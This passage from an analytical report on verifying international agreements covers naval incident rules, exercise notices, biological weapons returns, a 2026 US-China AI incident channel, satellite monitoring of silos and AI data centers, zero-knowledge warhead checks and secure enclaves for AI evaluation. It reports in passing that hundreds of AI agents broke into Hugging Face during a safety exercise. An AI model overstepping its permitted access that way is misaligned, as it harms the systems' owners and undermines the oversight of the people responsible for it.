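John Lehman, the U.S. Navy secretary, said in 1985 that incidents were "way down" from the 1960s and early 1970s. His judgment deserves some weight because he was building up the fleet against the Soviet Union and had no reason to flatter Moscow. But the agreement didn't stop deliberate confrontation. In 1988 Soviet ships bumped two American warships that had entered waters the Soviet Union claimed off Crimea.

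Navies that intended to go on competing could sign such an agreement because it made competition safer for both, which may be why it lasted. China has been less satisfied with similar arrangements it made with the United States in 1998 and 2014. Chinese officers object that safety rules make it easier for American ships and aircraft to patrol near China, while Chinese forces rarely patrol near the United States. The Pentagon said in 2023 that it had counted more than 180 risky Chinese intercepts of American aircraft in two years, more than in the previous decade.

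### Notice of exercises in Europe

A large military exercise can hide preparations for an invasion, as Warsaw Pact maneuvers did before the invasion of Czechoslovakia in 1968. European states, the United States and Canada therefore agreed to announce their exercises, under rules that grew stricter over time.

| Agreement | Exercises to announce | Notice | Observers | Inspections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
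| Helsinki, 1975 | Over 25,000 troops, voluntarily | 21 days | If the host chose to invite them | None |
| Stockholm, 1986 | At least 13,000 troops or 300 tanks | 42 days | Compulsory from 17,000 troops | Up to three a year in each state |
| Vienna Document, 1999 version | At least 9,000 troops or 250 tanks | 42 days | Compulsory from 13,000 troops | Three a year, plus visits to declared units |

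These measures changed some behavior. Governments that had treated exercises as secret began to publish calendars of them, and in August 1987 American officers inspected Soviet maneuvers near Minsk. But compliance was weakest when the information mattered most. During the crisis in Poland, the Soviet Union announced its huge Zapad-81 exercise without giving the number of troops. In 2017 Russia declared 12,700 troops for another Zapad exercise, just under the threshold for compulsory observers, and Western governments believed the true number was several times higher. The Vienna Document also requires no advance notice of exercises that come as a surprise to the troops taking part. Russia called such an exercise for about 150,000 troops in February 2014, as its forces were seizing Crimea.

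The Vienna Document lets a state demand an explanation of unusual military activity, which is due within 48 hours. Ukraine did so in the spring of 2021, when Russian forces massed near its border. Russia did not attend the meeting that followed and later pulled some of the troops back. Ukraine asked again in February 2022 and got no answer, and Russia invaded that month. Russia's silence therefore did not reliably indicate what it would do. Russia had also said its troops in Belarus were there for a joint exercise, but some of them joined the invasion.

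### Returns under the Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans an entire class of weapons but has no inspectors. In 1986 its members agreed to exchange annual returns, and they expanded the forms in 1991. States use the returns to list high-security laboratories, defensive research, unusual disease outbreaks and vaccine plants, and to declare any past weapons program. Nobody checks the returns, and states that don't submit them face no penalty.

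Around 2010, about 70 members filed returns each year, which was fewer than half. By the early 2020s, membership had grown beyond 180 and about a hundred members filed, a little over half. Many of those that don't file are small states with few laboratories and few officials to fill in forms, so a missing return is weak evidence of a weapons program.

A submitted return is also weak evidence of compliance. The Soviet Union filed returns from 1987 while running the largest biological weapons program in history. Western governments learned its scale mainly from Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior scientist who defected in 1989. Russia admitted the program in its 1992 return, but the form probably didn't cause the admission, which followed the Soviet collapse and years of American and British pressure.

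### What each route proves

| Measure | What it reveals | What it proves | How it tends to fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents at Sea | Little that crews couldn't already see | That one encounter was safe | A government wants a confrontation |
| Notice of exercises | Size, place and timing of maneuvers | That the host was willing to announce them | False numbers, exempt exercises or silence in a crisis |
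| Biological returns | What each state chooses to declare | Almost nothing about secret programs | Missing or false returns |
| Inspections under a weapons treaty | Whether declared weapons match the limit, and sometimes much else | Compliance at the places inspected | Fear of spying, or a political break |

Confidence-building measures can still reduce false alarms without exposing more secrets, which stricter monitoring can't do. In the earlier illustration with moderate leakage, no deal was possible once monitors wrongly accused an honest party one time in six. Suppose advance notice explains enough innocent activity to cut false alarms to one in 20. A deal then works at any detection chance between 0.525 and 0.70. This benefit depends on honest notices. If a cheat can pass off an attack as an exercise, the notice also lowers the chance of detection.

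Supporters argue that these measures also make verified limits easier to reach. The best case is Europe, where the Soviet Union accepted compulsory inspections of exercises in 1986 and of its missile sites in the treaty it signed the following year. In 1987 the superpowers also agreed to open Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, permanently staffed offices for exchanging messages about missile launches. The centers later carried the notifications required by the missile treaty and then by New START. The centers are firmer evidence than the order of the agreements, because the same leaders wanted both agreements, whereas later treaties used the centers' equipment and trained staff.

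Critics see confidence-building measures as a substitute for verification. Members of the Biological Weapons Convention negotiated an inspection protocol for six years until the United States rejected it in 2001, arguing that it would miss cheats while exposing defense and commercial secrets. The voluntary returns that members submit as a confidence-building measure have been their only routine exchange of information since. But the returns are not to blame, because the United States would have had the same objections without them.

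The stronger criticism is that confidence-building measures can give cover to a government that wants time. It can attend every meeting and file every form while it builds what it likes, as the Soviet Union did with its returns, and rivals that would have prepared for the worst may relax. A government that makes a false declaration about a verified limit at least risks exposure by an inspector. The danger is therefore greatest where outsiders have few other ways to see what a government is doing, as in biology, and smaller where satellite images can show that a notice is false, as they did in early 2022.

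### The American and Chinese channel for AI incidents

In September 2026 US and Chinese officials discussed AI in New York, during trade talks led by Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) quotes China's commerce ministry calling this the first AI dialogue held under the trade mechanism. Officials of the two countries had already met about AI in Geneva in May 2024 but published no agreement.

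Both governments announced the results after President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington that week. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) sets their texts side by side. The American text announces a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using President Trump's preferred name for AI, with the next exchange "by November 2026". The Chinese text calls it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" and puts the next exchange "in November 2026". The texts otherwise match closely. In both, the two sides will exchange views on risks and benefits and set up a communication channel for incidents, but neither text limits what anyone may build.

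The American text also did not define an incident, as Stan (2026) pointed out in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. The United States had proposed alerts about incidents that threaten national security. According to *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), a commentary on the Chinese business site Huxiu, the two sides had not settled who decides what qualifies for an alert, and China did not want the United States to set the threshold alone. By mid-November, public statements still did not explain who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

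VOA, the American government's broadcaster, asked specialists what the channel might cover. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, suggested that one trigger would be an AI agent breaking into computers in either country. This had already happened in July, when nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a safety exercise. Triolo said that each government would first have to make its own AI companies report serious incidents so that it had the information to share.

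Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that the dialogue could help both governments understand the risks and serve as a confidence-building measure. He also thought the September results might be close to the most the relationship would allow, because China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up. He seems right to classify the dialogue as a confidence-building measure. The channel resembles the Incidents at Sea agreement more than an arms treaty, since two rivals that intend to keep competing can both gain from avoiding accidents.

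The channel lacks one advantage of the naval agreement. A captain can see the other ship, but the victim of an AI intrusion may not know who sent the agent or whether the intrusion was deliberate. Suppose a government finds 100 intrusions by a rival's agents, of which 80 were accidents. If the rival reports 60 of the accidents and only two of the 20 deliberate attacks, about 97 percent of the reported intrusions are accidents, compared with 53 percent of the unreported ones. If it instead reports 15 of the attacks as accidents, the figure is 80 percent for both groups, and an alert no longer helps distinguish accidents from attacks. Reporting also has a drawback, because an honest alert reveals to a rival what one's agents can do and which safeguards failed. Triolo expects the channel's durability to depend on how well it protects such information.

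Huxiu argues that a near miss prompted the channel. It cites a CNN report that in spring 2026 an AI chatbot used by American special operations analysts wrongly concluded that a Chinese cargo ship was carrying nuclear weapons parts to Iran. American forces were preparing to board the ship when a senior analyst rejected the finding. The Pentagon declined to comment, and neither government has linked the case to the channel, so Huxiu's evidence is mainly that the incident came first. A call to Beijing might have made the Americans recheck the finding, but a Chinese denial would not have settled the matter, because Beijing would have denied a real shipment too.

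China's record with other channels gives some reason for caution. After a Chinese fighter collided with an American reconnaissance plane in 2001, the American ambassador spent hours calling officials who didn't answer. In August 2022 China cancelled maritime safety talks to protest a visit to Taiwan by Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House. The AI dialogue belongs to a trade mechanism, so a quarrel over tariffs or chips could interrupt it. It has continued despite some strain, including American accusations in September that six Chinese companies had copied American models.

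### The exchange due by November

On 10 November Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Such an exchange would go further than the September texts. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after Washington had tightened its restrictions on Chinese access to advanced chips.

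Bessent said afterward that they had agreed that no major military operation should start without a human being involved. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included this. China's state news agency, Xinhua, reported Xi saying only that the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). In 2024, Xi and President Biden had made a narrower pledge in writing that humans would control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

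The new understanding covers far more decisions and is far harder to check. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. An outsider who sees a missile launch can't tell whether an officer weighed the decision or just approved a machine's recommendation.

Trump also announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails", but gave no details, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). In the same week he said that "whoever wins SI wins". Cui Fan, an economist at a Beijing university, told Global Times that Washington seems to want to manage the risks jointly while keeping its technological lead. That description fits a government that seeks restraint to prevent accidents but advantage in everything else. Such a government can welcome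 a hotline and still refuse verified limits.

The promised exchange was probably separate from the Shenzhen summit. The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reported that the two sides had set the next round of the dialogue for 27 November, and on 24 November the Chinese magazine Caixin still described it as due that month. Public reports do not show whether the session took place, and neither government is known to have announced a result. The incident channel also had no published threshold for an alert.

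## Satellite imagery and open sources as checking without consent

A government that can photograph its rival from orbit doesn't have to wait for the rival to answer a message or admit an inspector, so better satellites make more deals possible. Companies now sell satellite pictures to anyone who can pay, so small states and private researchers can check things that only a few great powers could check during the Cold War. They don't need the host's permission, which Open Skies flights required.

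The same pictures show an attacker where to aim. 24tv.ua's *Спутниковая разведка за 15 минут* describes a system that lets Ukrainian troops at the front order images from Vantor, an American company known as Maxar until 2025, and receive them on their phones and tablets about 15 minutes after the satellite takes them. Delivery used to take hours or days, long enough for a missile launcher to move. Participants in trials said the system cut the time between finding and hitting some targets by 90 percent. Ukraine is defending itself, but an invader could use the same service.

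An invented example shows how the two effects work against each other. Suppose a government considering an attack values peace at 3, a surprise attack at 10, and an attack the victim sees coming at −5. The victim notices the preparations 40 percent of the time without satellites and 50 percent of the time with them. Satellites also help the attacker choose targets, which raises the value of a surprise attack to 15.

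| Who has satellites | Value of attacking | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Neither side | 4 | Attack |
| Only the victim | 2.5 | Peace |
| Only the attacker | 7 | Attack |
| Both sides | 5 | Attack |

In the bottom row, satellites make war more attractive than it was without them. If better targeting raised the value of a surprise to only 10.5, satellites on both sides would keep the peace. We would need historical data to tell which effect is larger in practice.

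### Satellites and serious clashes, 1950 to 2010

*Spying from Space* (Early and Gartzke, 2021), the main statistical study, covers pairs of states between 1950 and 2010. A pair was significantly less likely to have a military dispute with heavy casualties if either the potential attacker or the potential target owned reconnaissance satellites, and the effect was strongest if both did. In a summary for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, Early and Gartzke add that satellite owners were less likely to be attacked in major disputes. This held after they accounted for national power, distance, alliances and existing rivalries.

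Their explanation is that satellites are an unusually open kind of spying. A human spy is useless once discovered, and a government that learns of a hacked computer repairs it. Everyone knows satellites are overhead, but they are hard to hide from and hard to stop without starting a war. A state planning a surprise attack therefore knows its victim may see it coming, and a state that expects to see an attack coming has less reason to strike first.

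This doesn't explain why pairs in which only the potential attacker had satellites also fought less, since that is the case in the table where an attacker gains the most. Early and Gartzke answer that an obvious and lasting advantage tends to produce concessions. A victim that knows its rival expects 7 from an attack may offer terms worth 7, and that year then counts as peaceful in the data. They also note that states are eager to acquire satellites and reluctant to share them, as one would expect if owners gain at others' expense. The study is therefore good evidence that satellites and serious wars seldom went together, but it does not measure who got the better terms when there was no war, and a state seeking advantage could have gained a great deal from its satellites without fighting.

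The result is also only a correlation. Few states owned reconnaissance satellites before 2010, and most of the early owners also had nuclear weapons, which may have deterred the same wars. Because the same few countries acquired both technologies within a few decades, adjusting for a country's power can't fully separate the effects of the two.

The data end before two large wars that don't fit the theory well. Russia had satellites when it invaded Ukraine in 2022, and Ukraine's American partners were watching the build-up. The United States and Israel also had satellites when they attacked Iran. Gartzke and Early argue that images of Russian forces help Ukraine prepare its defenses and take the initiative. So imagery may have made the invasion less successful, but it did not prevent it.

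### What private pictures do to official secrets

Governments use satellites to monitor rivals and decide what to publish. In *Private Eyes in the Sky*, Lin-Greenberg and Milonopoulos (2021) studied what happens to public support for leaders when private companies can publish satellite images too. They argue that these companies, and others with access to their images, give voters another source of information, so leaders lose some control over what voters learn about foreign affairs.

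Commercial satellite imagery helps verification by making it easier to accuse a government in public. A government that finds a violation with a secret satellite may not want to reveal how well the satellite sees, but newspapers can print a commercial picture, and a skeptical ally can buy its own copy. But publicity can make it harder for two governments to settle a suspected breach quietly, especially if hawks on either side are looking for a reason to abandon talks.

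### The Chinese silo fields of 2021

In June 2021 Jeffrey Lewis and Decker Eveleth, researchers at the Middlebury Institute in California, identified 119 nearly identical construction sites in the desert near Yumen, in western China. They used commercial images from Planet Labs, a company that photographs most of the world's land every day. The sites lay about three kilometers apart in a grid, and many had large covers that resembled those analysts had seen over missile silos at a Chinese training ground.

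A month later Matt Korda and Hans Kristensen of the Federation of American Scientists reported a second silo field near Hami, in Xinjiang. Covers stood over at least 14 sites, and workers had cleared the ground for 19 more. Korda and Kristensen projected a total of about 110 silos from the outline of the grid, so most of that figure was inferred. In August an analyst at the U.S. Air Force's China Aerospace Studies Institute described a third, smaller field in Inner Mongolia.

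The Chinese government did not confirm what it was building, and some Chinese commentators said the Yumen site was a wind farm. Further pictures showed no turbines, which made that claim implausible.

The images could not show whether the silos would hold missiles. China might have planned to fill all of them, or to move a few missiles among many silos so that an enemy would have to aim at every one, as the United States had once considered doing. Roughly 300 silos could mean 900 warheads if each held a missile with three warheads, or 30 if China deployed one single-warhead missile for every ten silos. In December 2025 the Pentagon estimated that China had probably loaded more than 100 missiles into the three fields, but outsiders could not check this intelligence judgment from images of closed silos.

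Silos are among the easiest weapons to count from orbit. That is why the superpowers could limit their missile launchers in 1972 without inspectors, and satellites could check a similar limit on Chinese silos. But China had already refused to join arms talks, and the pictures gave it no reason to change its mind, so no negotiation followed the discovery of its silos. U.S. Strategic Command, which runs American nuclear forces, remarked that the public was finding out what the command had been saying all along, and supporters of a larger American arsenal cited the silos as evidence for their case.

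### Estimating a data center's power from outside

AI data centers are also large and hard to hide. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how the research institute builds a public database of them from satellite pictures, local permits and company statements.

1. **Find the site.** News reports often give a rough location. Researchers then look for cooling equipment outside the building, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation, which together distinguish a data center from a warehouse.
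2. **Estimate the cooling.** Nearly all the electricity that computers use turns into heat. A statistical model converts the type, number and size of the cooling units and their fans into a cooling capacity.
3. **Estimate the power.** Some of the heat comes from lights and power supplies, so the researchers divide the cooling capacity by an overhead factor. The result is IT power, the electricity available to the computers.
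4. **Estimate the chips.** If nobody has disclosed which chips are inside, the researchers infer the type from what the owner was buying at the time, then divide the IT power by the power that each chip and its share of the equipment needs.

Analysts counted seven cooling towers at a Google building in Omaha, each with two fans 5.5 meters across, and estimated 210.5 megawatts of cooling. The flow of cooling water given in a permit works out to about 212 megawatts.

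Most estimates are less exact. Epoch AI thinks that 80 percent of its estimates of IT power are within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure. It once put a Microsoft building in Wisconsin at 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for its size, because it had mistaken one kind of cooling equipment for another. Standard Amazon data centers have no obvious cooling fans, yet one can hold tens of thousands of chips.

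The uncertainty matters if the estimates are to support an agreement. Suppose two powers limit each site to one gigawatt of IT power, and one accuses the other only when its estimate exceeds 1.4 gigawatts. If errors are equally likely in both directions, a site exactly at the limit would trigger a false accusation about one time in ten. In the earlier illustration, false alarms at that rate narrowed the range of workable deals without eliminating it. A site at 1.3 gigawatts would usually not trigger an accusation. Government satellites and repeated observations would give better estimates, but public estimates can so far support only a limit that tolerates fairly large errors.

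Imagery can also reveal construction that a state has not described in detail. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* follows a site in Inner Mongolia from land clearing in October 2023. The researchers judged that a building was running when they saw colored streaks over its cooling fans, because moving blades leave such streaks in satellite images. In March 2026 they also saw water vapor above some of the cooling towers, and in May cars were parked outside the next building. From these signs and other evidence, they estimated that the site's IT power rose from 42 megawatts in June 2025 to 170 in August 2026.

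The researchers estimate that Horinger has computing capacity equal to about 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that this is roughly 7 percent of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Memphis, the largest AI data center in the world. The comparison depends heavily on which chips Horinger uses. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* estimates that the Memphis site has 946 megawatts and the equivalent of 1.1 million H100s, or nearly 1,200 per megawatt. Horinger has fewer than 500 per megawatt because the researchers assume it uses Huawei's less efficient chips. If Huawei had somehow filled the buildings with chips as efficient as those at Colossus 2, Horinger's 170 megawatts would support the equivalent of about 200,000 H100s, and the cooling towers could look the same.

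Satellite images cannot show what the chips are doing. Cooling fans run whether a company is training a dangerous new model, answering customers' questions or running a weather forecast. Often nobody outside the companies knows who is renting the machines. Outsiders can therefore partly check a limit on the total power of AI sites without consent, but not a ban on training certain models or a rule about safety tests. Checking even the power limit would require a nearly complete list of sites. In December 2026 Epoch AI estimated that its database covered 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a plausible range of 30 to 79 percent, and said that many sites below 100 megawatts could add up to a significant amount.

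Satellite imagery can already expose exaggerated claims. When Elon Musk announced that Colossus 2 had reached one gigawatt, Epoch AI's images indicated about 350 megawatts of cooling, according to 3DTested's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity*. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compared announcements with images of Musk's Memphis site and a data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, and found inconsistencies at both. Such exaggeration resembles the Soviet missile claims that led the United States to speed up its own missile program in the late 1950s. A rival that can check an announcement against imagery has less reason to speed up in response.

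Accurate information may speed up the race, though. American officials who see how small Horinger is could be reassured that China is far behind, or decide that they can win by pressing on. Chinese officials reading the same figures could conclude that they must build faster.

### Who can withhold the pictures

Satellites can monitor a state without its consent, but anyone who lacks satellites needs a supplier willing to provide images. Iraq had been buying French satellite images when it invaded Kuwait in 1990, and France then refused to sell it more, which in this case hurt the aggressor.

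In March 2025 a refusal to share imagery hurt a country under attack. After President Trump quarreled publicly with President Volodymyr Zelensky at the White House, the United States paused its intelligence sharing with Ukraine. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which buys commercial imagery for the American government, also suspended Ukraine's access to its system for sharing that imagery. Maxar, the main supplier, confirmed that the U.S. government had made the decision. Access returned within about a week, after Ukraine accepted an American proposal for a 30-day ceasefire.

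The interruption was too short, and overlapped too much with the pause in other help, to show how much losing these images alone hurt Ukraine, which also had radar images from ICEYE, a Finnish company. But the interruption does show that a supplier can use imagery as leverage in a dispute about something else. In October 2026 military-grade Starlink receivers, which Ukraine uses for communications, stopped working on fast-moving drones. The Straits Times' *Order to limit Starshield for Ukraine came from inside White House* reported this while Trump was pressing Kyiv to stop attacking Russian refineries. A senior American official denied that the president had asked for the limit.

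The longest interruption in commercial imagery came with the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026.

| Date in 2026 | Restriction by Planet Labs |
|---|---|
| 6 March | Four-day delay on new images of the Gulf states, but not of Iran |
| 10 March | Two-week delay on images of the Middle East |
| 4 April | Indefinite withholding of images of Iran and the conflict region, back to 9 March |
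| By early July | Images of Iran available again, but limits remain for Israel, Lebanon, Iraq and Gaza |

The April step followed a government request to all imagery providers. Planet described it as a request to act "voluntarily", according to Free Press Journal's *Eyes in the Sky Go Dark*. Shakil (2026), in *Satellite firm Planet Labs to indefinitely withhold Iran war images*, reported that Vantor told Reuters nobody in the government had contacted it. Vantor was applying its own controls to parts of the region. TRT World's *Leading satellite firm holds Gulf states images for 96 hours* reports that Vantor had never released pictures of American or allied bases.

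These companies can't easily refuse a voluntary request from the government. American law lets the government restrict high-resolution imagery for national security or foreign policy reasons, and the companies need licenses to operate, according to AFP's *US Satellite Company Planet Labs Announces Blackout On Middle East War Pics* (2026). They also depend heavily on government contracts.

Washington had good reason to worry about targeting, since Iran was firing at American bases across the Gulf. It also had reason to avoid embarrassment. According to a New York Times report recounted in *US blocks satellite imagery to conceal the impact of its strikes* (Abdel-Ghani, 2026), commercial images early in the war revealed strikes on civilian buildings in Iran and more damage to American bases than the administration had admitted.

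The length of the delay is some evidence of which worry was greater. Hitting a mobile launcher requires pictures that are only minutes old, so a delay of a few days protects it. Pictures two weeks old work almost as well for finding a silo field or a data center, because construction takes years. A two-week delay would have protected moving forces while preserving most long-term checking. Indefinite withholding also prevented long-term checking, which is harder to justify by the safety of troops, though it did keep Iran from seeing which of its missiles had hit fixed targets. Some specialists told Reuters that Iran might be getting commercial images through America's adversaries anyway. If so, the withholding hindered journalists and researchers more than it hindered Iran.

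Planet released about 250,000 images showing damage at nearly 800 Iranian military sites when it reopened its archive, according to Israel National News' *Satellite photos show scope of damage to Iran*. Jeremy Binnie, an analyst at the defense publisher Janes, told the BBC that the damage was consistent with American and Israeli reports. The images Washington had wanted withheld supported its account of the campaign against military targets, but three months late. LB.ua's *BBC* (2026) noted that the blackout had made independent assessment harder.

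By November the restrictions covered wide areas of the Gulf, Gaza and Lebanon, including places without an official American military presence, Abdel-Ghani writes. The House Intelligence Committee had asked for a new plan to regulate satellite companies that hold government contracts. On 30 November Euronews' *Washington kérésére műholdképeket tartanak vissza a közel-keleti háborúról* (2026) reported that companies were still withholding pictures of the war at Washington's request. The limits also hinder outside monitoring of Iran's nuclear program while Iran is keeping international inspectors away from the bombed sites.

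Great powers lose little from such restrictions because they have their own satellites. China could still photograph American data centers if Washington told Planet and Vantor to stop selling pictures of them. Those without satellites would lose more, including the independent analysts who found the silos and a small state that wants to know whether two larger ones are keeping an agreement. Epoch AI buys images from Vantor and from Airbus, a European company. It also uses free pictures from the European Sentinel-2 satellites, but these are too coarse to count cooling fans. Experts in the New York Times report warned that American restrictions could send customers to Chinese companies, whose government could also withhold images.

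### Automating the analysis

Finding the silo fields required people who knew what to look for and had time to search a desert. Forethought proposes automating such work with AI systems that gather and cross-check public evidence, so that many more people can get professional-quality investigations. Epoch AI already automates part of this work, often using AI tools to search permit databases and find company statements, though its staff still do some of the searching and inspection by hand.

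Automation would make it easy to look everywhere, but when violations are rare, most alarms can be false. Suppose a system checks 10,000 industrial sites, of which ten are forbidden, and flags 90 percent of the forbidden sites and 1 percent of the innocent ones. It then flags nine forbidden sites and about 100 innocent ones, so roughly 8 percent of the flagged sites are real violations. If a second, independent source, such as electricity records, confirms 90 percent of the real cases and clears 95 percent of the false ones, about eight real violations and five innocent sites remain. The second source eliminates most of the false alarms, and a state that wants to hide something will try to remove or fake that source.

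Independent records are also easier to find in some countries than in others. American local authorities publish air-quality permits that can include the number of backup generators, the planned buildings and blueprints. Many other governments publish nothing comparable. An automated analyst working for Beijing would therefore learn more about American data centers than one working for Washington would learn about Chinese ones, regardless of which government was more willing to accept limits.

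## Tests of ways to prove compliance without exposing secrets

Satellites can count the cooling towers of an AI data center, but only someone with access to its computers can find out what those computers are doing. Governments and companies fear that kind of access most. Because parties can make more deals when checks reveal less, engineers have tried to build checks that settle one agreed question and reveal almost nothing else.

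Structured transparency is the general idea behind these checks. *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (2020), by Andrew Trask, Drexler and others, sets out five parts of it. Trask is at OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds software for sharing data under such controls. To illustrate the five parts, suppose each household sharing the well fixes a sealed box to its water meter, with a light that turns green if the household has used no more than its share.

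| Part | What it means for the box |
|---|---|
| Input privacy | Nobody outside sees the meter readings |
| Output privacy | The light doesn't let the neighbor work out anything else, such as when the family is away |
| Input verification | The box reads the real meter, and all the water passes through it |
| Output verification | The box applies the agreed rule, so green means what it should |
| Flow governance | Neither household can change the box or the rule alone |

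Engineering helps most with keeping the readings private and applying the rule correctly, and least with verifying the inputs, because even a perfect box cannot detect a second well that a household has dug.

### Checking a warhead without learning its design

New START inspectors counted objects under covers and assumed that each was a warhead. This was reasonable because each object used up part of the host's limit, so the host had no reason to pass off dummies as warheads. Under a treaty that required states to dismantle warheads, a host could gain by destroying dummies and keeping the real weapons, so inspectors would need proof that each object was genuine. Radiation detectors can supply that proof, but a full measurement also reveals the weapon's design.

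One method uses an information barrier, a sealed electronic box between the detector and the inspector. The detector takes the full measurement, and a computer checks it against agreed criteria, such as whether the object contains weapons-grade plutonium. The inspector sees only a red or green light. The United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on such systems from 1996 to 2002, and Britain and Norway later built one together. In a 2009 exercise, Norway played the nuclear power and British inspectors checked a mock weapon that contained radioactive cobalt in place of plutonium.

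The weakness is that the box briefly holds the secret. The host worries that it stores or transmits the measurement, and the inspector worries that it shows green whatever it measures. Each side wants to be the last to examine the electronics before the test, but only one can be.

*A Zero-Knowledge Protocol for Nuclear Warhead Verification* (Glaser, Barak and Goldston, 2014) proposes a verification method that never records the secret. It is a physical version of a zero-knowledge proof, a procedure that convinces a checker that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

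An example with marbles shows how this works. Suppose Alice has two cups of 40 marbles and wants to convince Bob that the numbers match without telling him the number. She secretly puts 60 marbles in each of two buckets. Bob decides which cup to empty into which bucket, then counts 100 marbles in both. If one cup held 45, Alice could hide the difference only by putting 55 in one of the buckets, and half the time Bob would empty the 45 into the other bucket and count 105 and 95. After ten rounds with freshly filled buckets, she would have one chance in 1,024 of going undetected. If Alice is honest, Bob always counts 100 and learns only that the cups match.

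With warheads, the procedure runs as follows.

1. The inspectors obtain one warhead they believe is genuine, for example by choosing it from a deployed missile, since a state is unlikely to arm its missiles with dummies. This is the reference.
2. The host secretly prepares two identical sets of detectors. These contain tiny droplets that turn into bubbles when neutrons strike them, so they need no electronics. The host preloads them with bubbles in the pattern of a photographic negative of the warhead.
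3. The inspectors choose which set goes behind the reference and which behind the object they are checking.
4. A machine fires high-energy neutrons through both objects into the detectors.
5. The inspectors count the bubbles. If the objects match, the negative and the new image cancel out, and every detector shows the total that the two sides agreed on beforehand.

Suppose the agreed total is 10,000 bubbles, and at one spot the genuine warhead lets through enough neutrons to make 4,000. The host preloads about 6,000. Neutron counts vary at random by roughly their square root, so the detector shows 10,000, give or take 100. A dummy that lets through enough neutrons for 4,500 bubbles gives a reading of about 10,500, far outside the normal variation. The preload has to vary at random too. If the host put in exactly 6,000 bubbles every time, the total would vary by only about 63, the square root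 of 4,000, and an inspector who repeated the test could work out the warhead's secret count from that variation.

The 2014 proposal rested on computer simulations in which material was missing from a test object. Philippe, Goldston, Glaser and d'Errico (2016) then built a working version at Princeton and tested it with 14-million-electronvolt neutrons on arrangements of steel and aluminum cubes about five centimeters across. The system could confirm that two arrangements were identical without revealing their shape or composition.

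This kind of neutron image reveals little about which isotopes an object contains, so it might not expose a dummy made with the wrong ones. Vavrek, Henderson and Danagoulian (2018) demonstrated another method, sensitive to isotopes, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. They shone a beam of high-energy photons through a stand-in warhead onto a foil whose composition the inspector wouldn't know. The foil scrambled the signal, but comparing it with a reference still distinguished genuine stand-ins from hoaxes.

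These methods were designed to withstand a major state, and the bubble detectors are the most convincing example because they leave no electronic record to steal. But the test shows only that an object matches the reference, so the inspectors must trust the reference. If an honest host places a warhead slightly out of line, the images no longer cancel, and the inspectors may see the outline of an edge. Neither experiment used a real warhead, so it is still unknown how the methods would work inside a weapons plant with both sides watching for tricks.

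### Sealed computers

AI companies' secrets are data, so a procedure can check them without a physical object. Cryptographers can produce true zero-knowledge proofs that a particular AI model gave a particular answer, but these take a lot of computation. *zkLLM* (Sun, Li and Zhang, 2024) reports that it took up to 15 minutes to prove one run of a model with 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine what a model does. A company that answers millions of questions a day couldn't prove every answer this way.

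Confidential computing is much faster because it relies on protected hardware instead of mathematical proof. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) explains it with the example of a customer who rents a computer and doesn't trust its owner. The manufacturer builds secret numbers into each chip, which the chip uses to sign messages that anyone can check. When a protected area, called an enclave, starts up, the chip encrypts everything in the enclave's memory with a temporary key. It also issues a signed fingerprint of the software the enclave is running, which is called attestation. The customer sends data only if this fingerprint matches that of the software they expected.

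Two parties can use the same enclave if each has read the software and checks the fingerprint. The standard example is two millionaires who want to know which of them is richer. Each sends a bank balance to the enclave, which reports who is richer and deletes the balances.

Testing an AI model is harder because the software can contain secrets. The model's owner may not want to show all the code that runs the model, and the tester may not want to show how it grades the answers. OpenMined's tools let each side approve code it can't fully read. Each side blacks out parts of its own code, and software confirms that the hidden parts use only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out.

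### The 2024 trial with stand-ins

In 2024 OpenMined tried the procedure with Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and the UK AI Security Institute (then the AI Safety Institute), a government body that tests AI models. Anthropic acted as the party with a secret model but supplied GPT-2, a 2019 model that anyone can download. The institute acted as the party with secret test questions but supplied five rows of CAMEL-bio, a public collection of biology questions.

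*Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes a test that a researcher first wrote using made-up versions of the model and the data. Both organizations then reviewed and signed the code. The enclave, on a Microsoft server, received the real model and data, ran the test, sent the results to the researcher and shut down.

The whole process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on one call, but moving the assets, running the test and returning the results took only 1 minute and 11 seconds. Most of the delay came from people agreeing on what to run. The participants found the security details hard to follow and wanted something as simple as the lock icon in a web browser. The researcher could see the model's full architecture, which a company would normally hide.

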